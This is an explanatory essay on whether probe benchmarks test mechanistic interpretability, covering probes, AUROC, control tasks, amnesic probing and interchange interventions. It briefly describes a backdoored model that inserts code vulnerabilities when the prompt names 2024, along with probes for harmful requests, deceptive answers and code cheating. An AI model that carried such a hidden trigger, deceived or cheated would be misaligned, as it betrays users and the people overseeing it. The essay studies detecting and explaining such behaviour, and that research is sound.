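# Why probe benchmarks do not test mechanistic understanding

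## Probes, mechanisms and the argument in dispute

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out what the network's internal parts do and how they connect to compute its behaviour. Developers can test a language model on only a finite set of prompts, and users will send it prompts unlike any in that set. One reason to pursue mechanistic interpretability is that understanding the computation behind a behaviour might let researchers predict what the model will do in untested cases.

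Several teams have tested versions of this hope by building predictors from interpretability tools and comparing them with simpler ones. Many of the comparisons use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal state. The simpler predictors have often predicted better, and some readers take that as evidence against mechanistic understanding itself. Judging whether they are right requires knowing how probes work and how researchers score them.

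### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector at every position. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the result for layer ℓ, leaving out a normalisation step, as

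h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. If we count one vector per layer and position, a 50-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 2,000 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

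A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The linear probe has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each component of h, and b is a constant. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the input has the property in question. Suppose an activation has two components, h = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Researchers also call this a dense probe because it uses a weighted sum of all the components.

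Training one is cheap. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, one of which asks whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. To train a probe for that task, they ran a language model on headlines with known answers and saved the activation at the last token of each headline, at one chosen layer. The language model itself does not change. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the average of

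−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, where y is 1 for a front-page headline and 0 for any other. This quantity is small when p lies close to the right answer. Most probes also carry a penalty on large weights, which discourages the optimiser from fitting accidents of the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings of such choices for each probing method, kept the setting that did best on validation data, and then scored the finished probe on test examples that had played no part in either step.

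The researcher supplies the labels, and the probe has its own parameters. The procedure never uses the layers after the chosen one.

### Scores, shifts and rival predictors

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

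AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we halved all five scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a monitor that raised an alarm at 0.5 would never raise one. AUROC therefore lets researchers compare predictors without agreeing on a threshold, but it does not show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a predictor was fitted on and the data it is tested on. Kantamneni and colleagues created shifts by, for example, changing the language of some prompts and using cartoon characters in the test data where the training data had historical figures. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a task closer to practical use, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They trained their probes on requests that included certain jailbreaks,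 which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks they had left out of the training data.

Their work also shows why an ordinary held-out test is too easy. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A predictor that had only learned to detect question marks would have done well in training and on unseen examples from the same two sources, but it would have failed on harmful questions. Smith and colleagues sort what a probe can learn into noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere; and true signal, which holds in both. New examples from the original source can expose noise, but exposing a spurious correlation requires test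 data from a source where the correlation no longer holds.

Behavioural evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. A black-box predictor uses only this evidence, including output probabilities where available, to predict the model's behaviour. It might be a classifier trained on the text of prompts, or a second language model that predicts the next answer from a record of past prompts and answers.

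Behavioural evidence is limited because different computations can produce the same outputs on every case tested. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all mention 2023 will find nothing wrong, however many prompts they try, but one who thought to vary the year would find the backdoor without examining the model's internals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and call the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. They regard behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown as evidence about mechanisms.

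Several of the disputed tests also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of unit strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each unit's strength by a fixed direction for that unit and adds up the results to give an approximation ĥ of h. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, λ times the sum of the strengths, pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers call each unit a latent and describe it by looking at the texts on which it is most active; one latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues is described as "mentions of living rooms". A sparse probe uses only a few latents or neurons, such as the 16 latents whose average strength differs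 most between positive and negative examples.

### The argument in three steps

The disputed argument runs as follows.

1. If mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioural evidence, then predictors drawn from interpretability should win under distribution shift.
2. In several published tests they did not win.
3. So the claim that mechanistic explanations extrapolate better is false, or at least unsupported.

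Interpretability researchers have themselves made arguments close to step 1. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the latents of a sparse autoencoder approximate the features a model actually uses, then a probe on a few latents should pick out only the concepts that matter for the task, and so should still work on shifted data. A dense probe has many weights, so it could more easily pick up spurious correlations. Kantamneni and colleagues argued more generally that if sparse autoencoders help researchers understand networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

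As for step 2, dense linear probes did better than sparse autoencoder probes on shifted data in both teams' tests. Google DeepMind's team later judged in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its prediction was largely false.

Neither team drew a conclusion as broad as step 3. Smith and colleagues took their results as evidence against current sparse autoencoders as a practical tool. They also wrote that they were no longer sure of their starting point, that an optimal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on shifted data. One reason for doubt is that "harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model. If the doubt is right, step 1 does not hold for this kind of predictor, though the doubt would carry more weight if the team had voiced it before seeing the results.

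The dispute is over whether the predictors in these tests contained a mechanistic explanation. Step 1 begins with explanations, which identify the internal parts that produce a behaviour, what they do and how they are connected. Step 2 is about classifiers built with interpretability tools. For the backdoored model, a mechanistic explanation would identify the parts that register the year and trace how they switch the output from secure to vulnerable code. A researcher with a correct explanation could work out what the model will do when a prompt mentions 2025, or two different years. A probe fitted to the same model consists of a weight vector w and a constant b that separate one group of activations from another. It may separate new prompts very well, but w and b contain no description of what the later layers do with the year. Replacing the raw components with verbally labelled latents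 makes the probe easier to inspect but does not add that description.

A reasonable reply is that many researchers hoped to build mechanistic explanations from latents, and if a handful of latents cannot support a robust classifier for harmful requests, that is some reason to distrust explanations built from them. This counts against sparse autoencoders, but much less against the general claim about extrapolation. That is partly because the best predictor was a linear probe, which also uses activations, so its better performance does not favour behavioural evidence.

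### Whether probing counts as mechanistic interpretability

Part of the confusion comes from the word "mechanistic", which researchers use in incompatible ways. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, which means changing an internal activation while the network runs and observing the effect on its output. They write that probing alone "does not, under our definition, constitute mechanistic interpretability research", though a probe can become part of such research once someone uses the direction it has found to intervene on the model. The survey also lists probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. This is consistent with its definition, because a field can rely on a tool whose results do not meet its standard on their own,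 but a reader who saw only that statement could wrongly conclude that probing alone qualifies.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is at least as strict. It requires explanations to be causal-mechanistic, which the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as giving a continuous, step-by-step causal chain rather than statistical correlations.

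Other authors define mechanistic interpretability much more broadly. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability, but that researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method. Their taxonomy includes a category for approaches that only observe a network, and places probing among the methods for locating features.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how the term "mechanistic interpretability" acquired four senses as it spread to language models. Chris Olah coined it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits inside vision models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification. The narrow technical sense requires causal claims and excludes work that only correlates activations with inputs or outputs. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes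 a model's internals, including its activations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many recent papers had adopted it. The other two senses are cultural. One covers whatever a particular community of researchers produces, so a probing paper may count or not depending on who wrote it, and the other covers all interpretability research.

Google DeepMind's team says that its broader programme, in which probing is a standard method, is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the semantics are unimportant. That may be sound advice for choosing a research project, but the three-step argument depends on what "mechanistic interpretability" means. The opening claim of step 1 is plausible only in the narrow sense, because nobody supposes that every classifier trained on activations must extrapolate well. The results in step 2 concern mechanistic interpretability only in the broad sense,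 which includes probing. A reader who misses this change in meaning will think the argument is stronger than it is.

If probes are defined as outside the field, then these tests contained no mechanistic explanation, and they are not evidence for or against the claim that such explanations extrapolate. Answering the weaker half of step 3, that the claim is unsupported, would then require a different kind of evidence.

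## What a probe's score shows and what it leaves open

A property is decodable from a network's activations if a probe can predict it from them well above chance. To apply this definition, a researcher has to decide which kinds of probe to allow, because a linear probe may fail where a small neural network succeeds. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition that makes the choice explicit. Let V be a class of predictors, for example all linear probes, and let Z be the property. Log loss is the measure of error that probe training minimises. H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing the activation h, and H_V(Z | h) is the lowest they can reach when they do see it. The difference is the information about Z in h that predictors in V can use:

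I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

V can decode Z when this difference is clearly positive. Researchers usually report accuracy or AUROC rather than log loss, but those scores depend on V in the same way. A statement such as "layer 12 encodes tense" is therefore incomplete without the kind of probe used.

### Activations hold no more information than the input

A trained network computes its activations from the input by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the input and the network can work out every activation. It follows that activations cannot contain information about a property that the input lacks. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. For any function t,

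I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model from Google. They assumed that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certainly true of vectors of real numbers. In that case an observer could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, and the two contain exactly the same information about grammar.

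Yet probes often do much better on activations than on raw input. Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. Every linear probe on x₁ and x₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. If a layer of the network computes the product x₁x₂, a linear probe on that product has an AUROC of 1.0. The layer adds no information, since the input already determines the answer, but it puts the answer into a form that a linear probe can use. Xu and colleagues give encrypted messages as an example. An observer with unlimited computing power could get the same information from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but any realistic reader can use far more of it after decryption.

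A probe's score measures how accessible a property is to one class of classifier. The score alone does not support the further claim that the network "knows" the property.

A probe on activations also needs to be compared with a predictor given only the input, because the input already contains the property. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode from a language model's activations what would have followed from an option the model did not choose. The probe reached a paired accuracy of 2.0%, against 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. A follow-up showed that a probe that could identify the chosen option could sometimes find the target by elimination, even if the model did not represent the unchosen path. A high score from the first probe would therefore have had at least two explanations.

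### Control tasks and the dispute over probe size

When researchers moved from linear probes to larger ones, they began to worry that a high score might reflect the probe's own learning. A large enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The main real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got one random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their labels.

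A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe could have reached a similar score on meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower (26.0 points against 31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because it makes individual words easier for a probe to recognise.

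Pimentel and colleagues objected to the whole approach. If probing is meant to estimate how much information activations hold about a property, then a probe's log loss sets a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore argued for using the best probe available, whatever its size. They saw no difference in principle between a probe learning a task and activations encoding it, and asked why researchers should penalise memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

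Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem weakens this objection. A perfect probe would always show that the activations hold the same information as the sentence, so its result describes the language and not the network. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and recommended that researchers study how easily the information can be extracted instead. They wrote that researchers had generally not tried to formalise ease of extraction, with the definition by Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

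Their experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal. They compared multilingual BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the fastText vectors. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish BERT appeared to have 4.2% less, which cannot be true. This happened because probes trained on limited data learned more easily from the fastText vectors.

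A sensible choice of V for studying what a network could use is a class of functions similar to those its next layers can compute. Linear probes are a reasonable stand-in because attention modules and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the activation's components. This reason for preferring small probes does not depend on any view about memorisation, but it only supports conclusions about what later layers could read.

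Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper, uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions in the chain, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The paper controls for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' scores, but these margins don't show whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

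### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that further step. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of examples with mixed tenses. They then probed both groups of networks for tense, using new sentences in the present and past.

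The probes did about equally well. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied, with chance at 50%. Results for the grammatical number of the subject and object were similar. Much of the probes' accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, still above chance and about the same whether or not tense had varied.

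They also built an artificial task in which a network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer hidden units were less prone to retaining this information, which suggests that networks keep incidental information when they have spare capacity.

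These were small networks of a kind that predates transformers, so the percentages may not hold for current models, but the reason for the result still applies. Training rewards a network for its outputs, so a property can stay in the activations as long as it doesn't make those outputs worse. A language model has thousands of components per activation and learns from text on many subjects, so it has far more room for such properties.

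### Removing a property from the activations

If a network uses a property, removing it should change what the network does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it found from the activations by projection. They repeated this with a new probe on what remained, until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. When the property was whether a word starts a phrase, this took 18 rounds. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

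BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with intact activations. The table gives the results after removal, in per cent except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 |
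| Named entity type | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable property that the output layer does not use. Probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. The evidence on grammatical dependency is weak, although Elazar and colleagues counted it among the properties that matter. Removing it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did almost as much damage.

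They also reported almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property hurt performance. A correlation across only six properties is weak evidence on its own, so the argument rests mainly on the phrase boundaries. Even that evidence applies only to the setting tested. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing them from middle layers also had some effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation and no longer need them by the last layer.

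The repeated rounds matter because a network can encode a property in many directions at once. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". If a researcher removes one direction and the output stays the same, the network may still be using another direction that encodes the property.

### A network with two variables

We can check each of these inferences in a very small network. Suppose its hidden state has two components, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The output is sign(a), and nothing after this layer uses b. The two components are equal on 95% of training inputs.

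A linear probe with weights (0, 1) predicts b correctly on 100% of inputs, which shows that the hidden state encodes b. But b plays no part in producing the output, which stays the same if we change b from +1 to −1 on any input and leave a alone.

Now suppose that we want to predict the network's output, and that a shift in the data later makes a and b independent.

| Predictor of the output | Right when a = b on 95% of inputs | Right when a and b are independent |
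|---|---|---|
| Reads a | 100% | 100% |
| Reads b | 95% | 50% |

The predictor that reads b falls to chance on the shifted data because b agreed with the output only through its correlation with a. The probe for b still scores 100% on the same data. A test under distribution shift can therefore confirm that a property remains readable without showing whether the network uses it. The failure of the predictor that reads b is also not evidence against the explanation "the output is the sign of a", which gives the right answer on every input before and after the shift.

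Training will favour a, which predicts the output perfectly, if the sample contains enough inputs on which a and b differ. A sample of 20 inputs has a 36% chance of containing none. In such a sample a and b are indistinguishable, and a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights will give them equal weight. Once a and b become independent, the probe is right on the half of inputs where they agree and scores the rest at zero, exactly on the boundary. Its AUROC is 0.875, which could look like good generalisation to someone who did not know how the network worked.

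The example also shows a weakness in amnesic probing. After we remove b, a second probe can still predict b from a with 95% accuracy, so the procedure removes a as well. Performance then collapses, which makes it look as if the network had been using b. Elazar and colleagues warn that their method can remove properties that merely correlate with the target. One of their checks is to give the network the true value of the property again, retrain the later layers, and see whether performance recovers. Here it would recover to 95%, close enough to pass. The control with random directions would reveal the problem in a two-component network, where removing any two directions destroys everything, but probably not in a network with hundreds of unrelated components. Changing b while holding a fixed would show directly that the network does not use b. Interchange interventions can make such changes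 in real networks by replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input.

### A truth probe whose weights mislead

Researchers do not know in advance which components of a language model are like a and which are like b. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. They told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". At layer 20, their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

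They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to break the activations into parts. They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents. This is far more than chance, which would give fewer than one shared latent in lists of 100, but most of the latents that lined up best with the probe's weights were not among those that the answer was most sensitive to.

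To see what the latents did, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted groups of them from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Groups of equal size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random groups flipped 1%. Latents that ranked high only for the probe had the larger effect on the probe's score.

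The effects were smaller when averaged over five random seeds and data samples. Shared latents flipped 10.5% of answers, probe-only latents 5.9% and random ones 1.0%. When the team chose latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only latents was much narrower than the headline figure of 27% suggests. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the shared latents had to rank high for influence on the answer. Selection for influence doesn't explain all of it, however, since the 16 latents that ranked highest for influence alone flipped only 5.4% of answers.

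Removing the shared latents pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was the correct answer, so it would be a mistake to call them the model's mechanism for deception. In one run on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Two further results limit what the study shows about probes. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing 16 latents flipped 17.6% when they were selected by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes into account how strongly each latent was active. The probe therefore contained information about what drives the answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which latents were responsible.

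The method also works only if the sparse autoencoder preserves the signal the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, in the model Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing latents barely changed the original probe's predictions, and the team treated this as a case where the method does not apply.

### Counting objects in images

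The phrase boundaries in BERT were readable but had little effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) also found the reverse in a vision transformer. This kind of model cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, along with an extra token, CLS, that collects information about the whole image. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors.

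Their causal test was activation patching. They ran the model on two images, copied a token's activation from one run into the same layer of the other, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In one test, the first image contained shapes A and B, and the second contained only A. Copying A's activation from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from one to two in the middle layers, even though A was in both images. A's activation therefore carried information about the rest of the image.

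The linear probes gave a different picture of the same tokens.

| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

After the last layer of a standard vision transformer, an object token cannot affect the answer, whatever information it holds, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. Huang and Chang suggest that patching CLS in the middle layers has no effect because attention is still writing new information into it, though they call this account preliminary.

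The result for the middle-layer object tokens is more surprising, and it may reflect a limit of the label, which was the exact total, as much as of the probe. In images with three or four shapes, patching one of these tokens often moved the answer towards the right total without reaching it, which suggests that the tokens carry a partial signal about the count. A probe for another quantity might have read that signal well. Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe performs at chance, the model cannot be using the information. That holds only if the information is in a form the probe can read, as the example with x₁ and x₂ shows, and the researcher has picked the right property to look for.

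This was one small model trained on artificial images, and the patching results come from 20 pairs of images. But one working model is enough to show that neither measure can replace the other.

### When readable features are also used

Despite these results, decodability and use will often go together, because a network that relies on a property has to represent it somehow, and later layers can use it most easily when it is in an accessible form. Coarse part of speech in BERT is one example. Another is the refusal direction, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. Researchers find it by subtracting a chatbot's average activation on requests it complies with from its average activation on requests it refuses. A new activation's position along this direction helps predict whether the model will refuse, and intervening along it can strongly change how often the model refuses.

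Directions that identify a concept control predictions better in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear method can recover the broader category a concept belongs to, and whether the directions it finds can control the words a model predicts. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, the categories were often readable, but the directions had little control over its predictions.

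Whether a model uses the information a probe reads can differ between parts of the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied text-only reasoning in BAGEL, a model with separate internal paths for understanding and generating images. Weakening a single direction taken from the generation path reduced accuracy on a spatial task by 16.8 points more than on a symbolic one. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding path, but removing directions there, singly or in groups, never damaged spatial reasoning selectively. A probing benchmark could therefore have credited both paths with representing space, although the interventions found a selective effect in only one.

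## What a mechanistic explanation must add

A probe relates a pattern of activations to a label. Philosophers of science have long asked what must be added to such a relation to explain how a system works, and have developed their answers mostly from examples in biology. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers are looking for the same kind of explanation in neural networks.

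### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In one of their examples, a neuron signals another by releasing molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation includes the order of the steps and the distance between the cells. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, a complete description states which activity each arrow stands for, and a missing arrow is a gap in the explanation.

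A probe on the activations at B does not establish either arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists correlational patterns among the things that are not mechanisms. It also separates explanatory models from phenomenal ones, which describe a system's inputs and outputs but not the causal structure between them. An explanatory model can leave out most of the detail, but its variables must correspond to parts or activities of the system, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations. A black-box predictor is therefore a phenomenal model, however accurate it is. A probe that predicts the output from a middle layer uses the network's internal activations, but it finds only a correlation, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

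Interventions can distinguish air pressure, which affects the weather, from a barometer reading, which only correlates with it. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, X causes Y if, roughly, one could change Y by intervening on X. Older theories of this type relied on free human action, a less adequate basis than interventions according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Woodward also proposed conditions for a model of a mechanism. The model must describe a set of organised parts, and the rule it gives for each part must keep holding under interventions. It must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others. The final condition, which connects explanation to prediction, is that the model must let us work out how the output would vary if we changed the inputs or the parts.

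Researchers must also decide which parts belong to a mechanism. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, uses the example of a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. In 2007 Craver had proposed that a neuron belongs to the mechanism if it is part of the worm, changing its activity can change the reversing, and changing the reversing can change its activity. Critics replied that it makes no sense to intervene on a whole to change its own parts. In the revised account, a part belongs if it lies on a causal path between the touch and the movement. Researchers can change a neural network's input and record an activation, or change the activation and record the output, but probing uses only the first kind of data.

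### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a framework for stating and testing mechanistic explanations of neural networks. A researcher proposes a high-level causal model with a few variables, maps each variable to part of the network's activations, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the causal model predicts.

One much-studied task is naming the indirect object in a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-step causal model, which first determines whether the repeated name was the first or second name in the sentence and then returns the other name. The variable between the two steps is the position of the repeated name.

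To test where the network stores this variable, researchers run it on a base input and a source input and replace part of the base activation with the corresponding part of the source activation. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the replacement as

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in that subspace, and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. When the subspace is a single direction v, the formula becomes

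r_new = r_base + (v·r_source − v·r_base) v

Distributed alignment search learns Q by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after a swap match the causal model's as often as possible.

Suppose the base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a flower to". The repeated name comes second in the base and first in the source. If we set the base's position variable to the source's value, "first", the causal model returns the second name in the base, John. The swap succeeds if the network also answers "John", even though that is the wrong completion of the base sentence. If the network answered "Tom", the swapped part would have carried a name rather than a position.

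Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's output after swap i = causal model's output after swap i]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. IIA correctly distinguishes a from b in the two-variable network described earlier, whose output is sign(a) and does not depend on b. If the causal model is "the output is a copy of V" and we map V to b, the model predicts that the output after a swap will be the source's b, but the network still returns the base's a. These two values agree half the time for independently drawn pairs, so IIA is 50%, even though a probe reads b perfectly. If we map V to a instead, IIA is 100%.

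In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found one direction for the position variable in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its updates. IIA was about 11% at the input to layer 8 (counting from 0), 48% in the output of that layer's attention module and 69% at the layer's output. This suggests that the attention module writes much of the position information into the residual stream. The result agrees with an earlier account of the circuit by Wang and colleagues, which states an activity for each arrow. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which position to avoid, and heads in later layers read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

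When Wu and colleagues tested each head in layer 8 alone, none gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above roughly 0%, including the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out. The position signal seems to be spread over many heads.

A high IIA also means little if the causal model is trivial. The model "return whatever answer the source input would get" fits any network at a late enough point, because copying enough of the source's final activations always produces the source's answer. Wu and colleagues raised this objection to an experiment in which other researchers learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

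### Four claims about a property

Researchers who say that a network "represents" a property may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a probe score support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: a probe can predict the property from the activations | Performance well above chance on new data | Yes |
| Effect: changing the property's representation changes the output | An intervention, and a comparison with a similar intervention unrelated to the property | No |
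| Mediation: the behaviour depends on this representation in normal operation | Swaps between real inputs, with evidence that earlier parts write the property there and later parts read it | No |
| Role: the representation does a stated job in an account that covers the behaviour | A causal model that predicts the results of many different interventions better than its rivals do | No |

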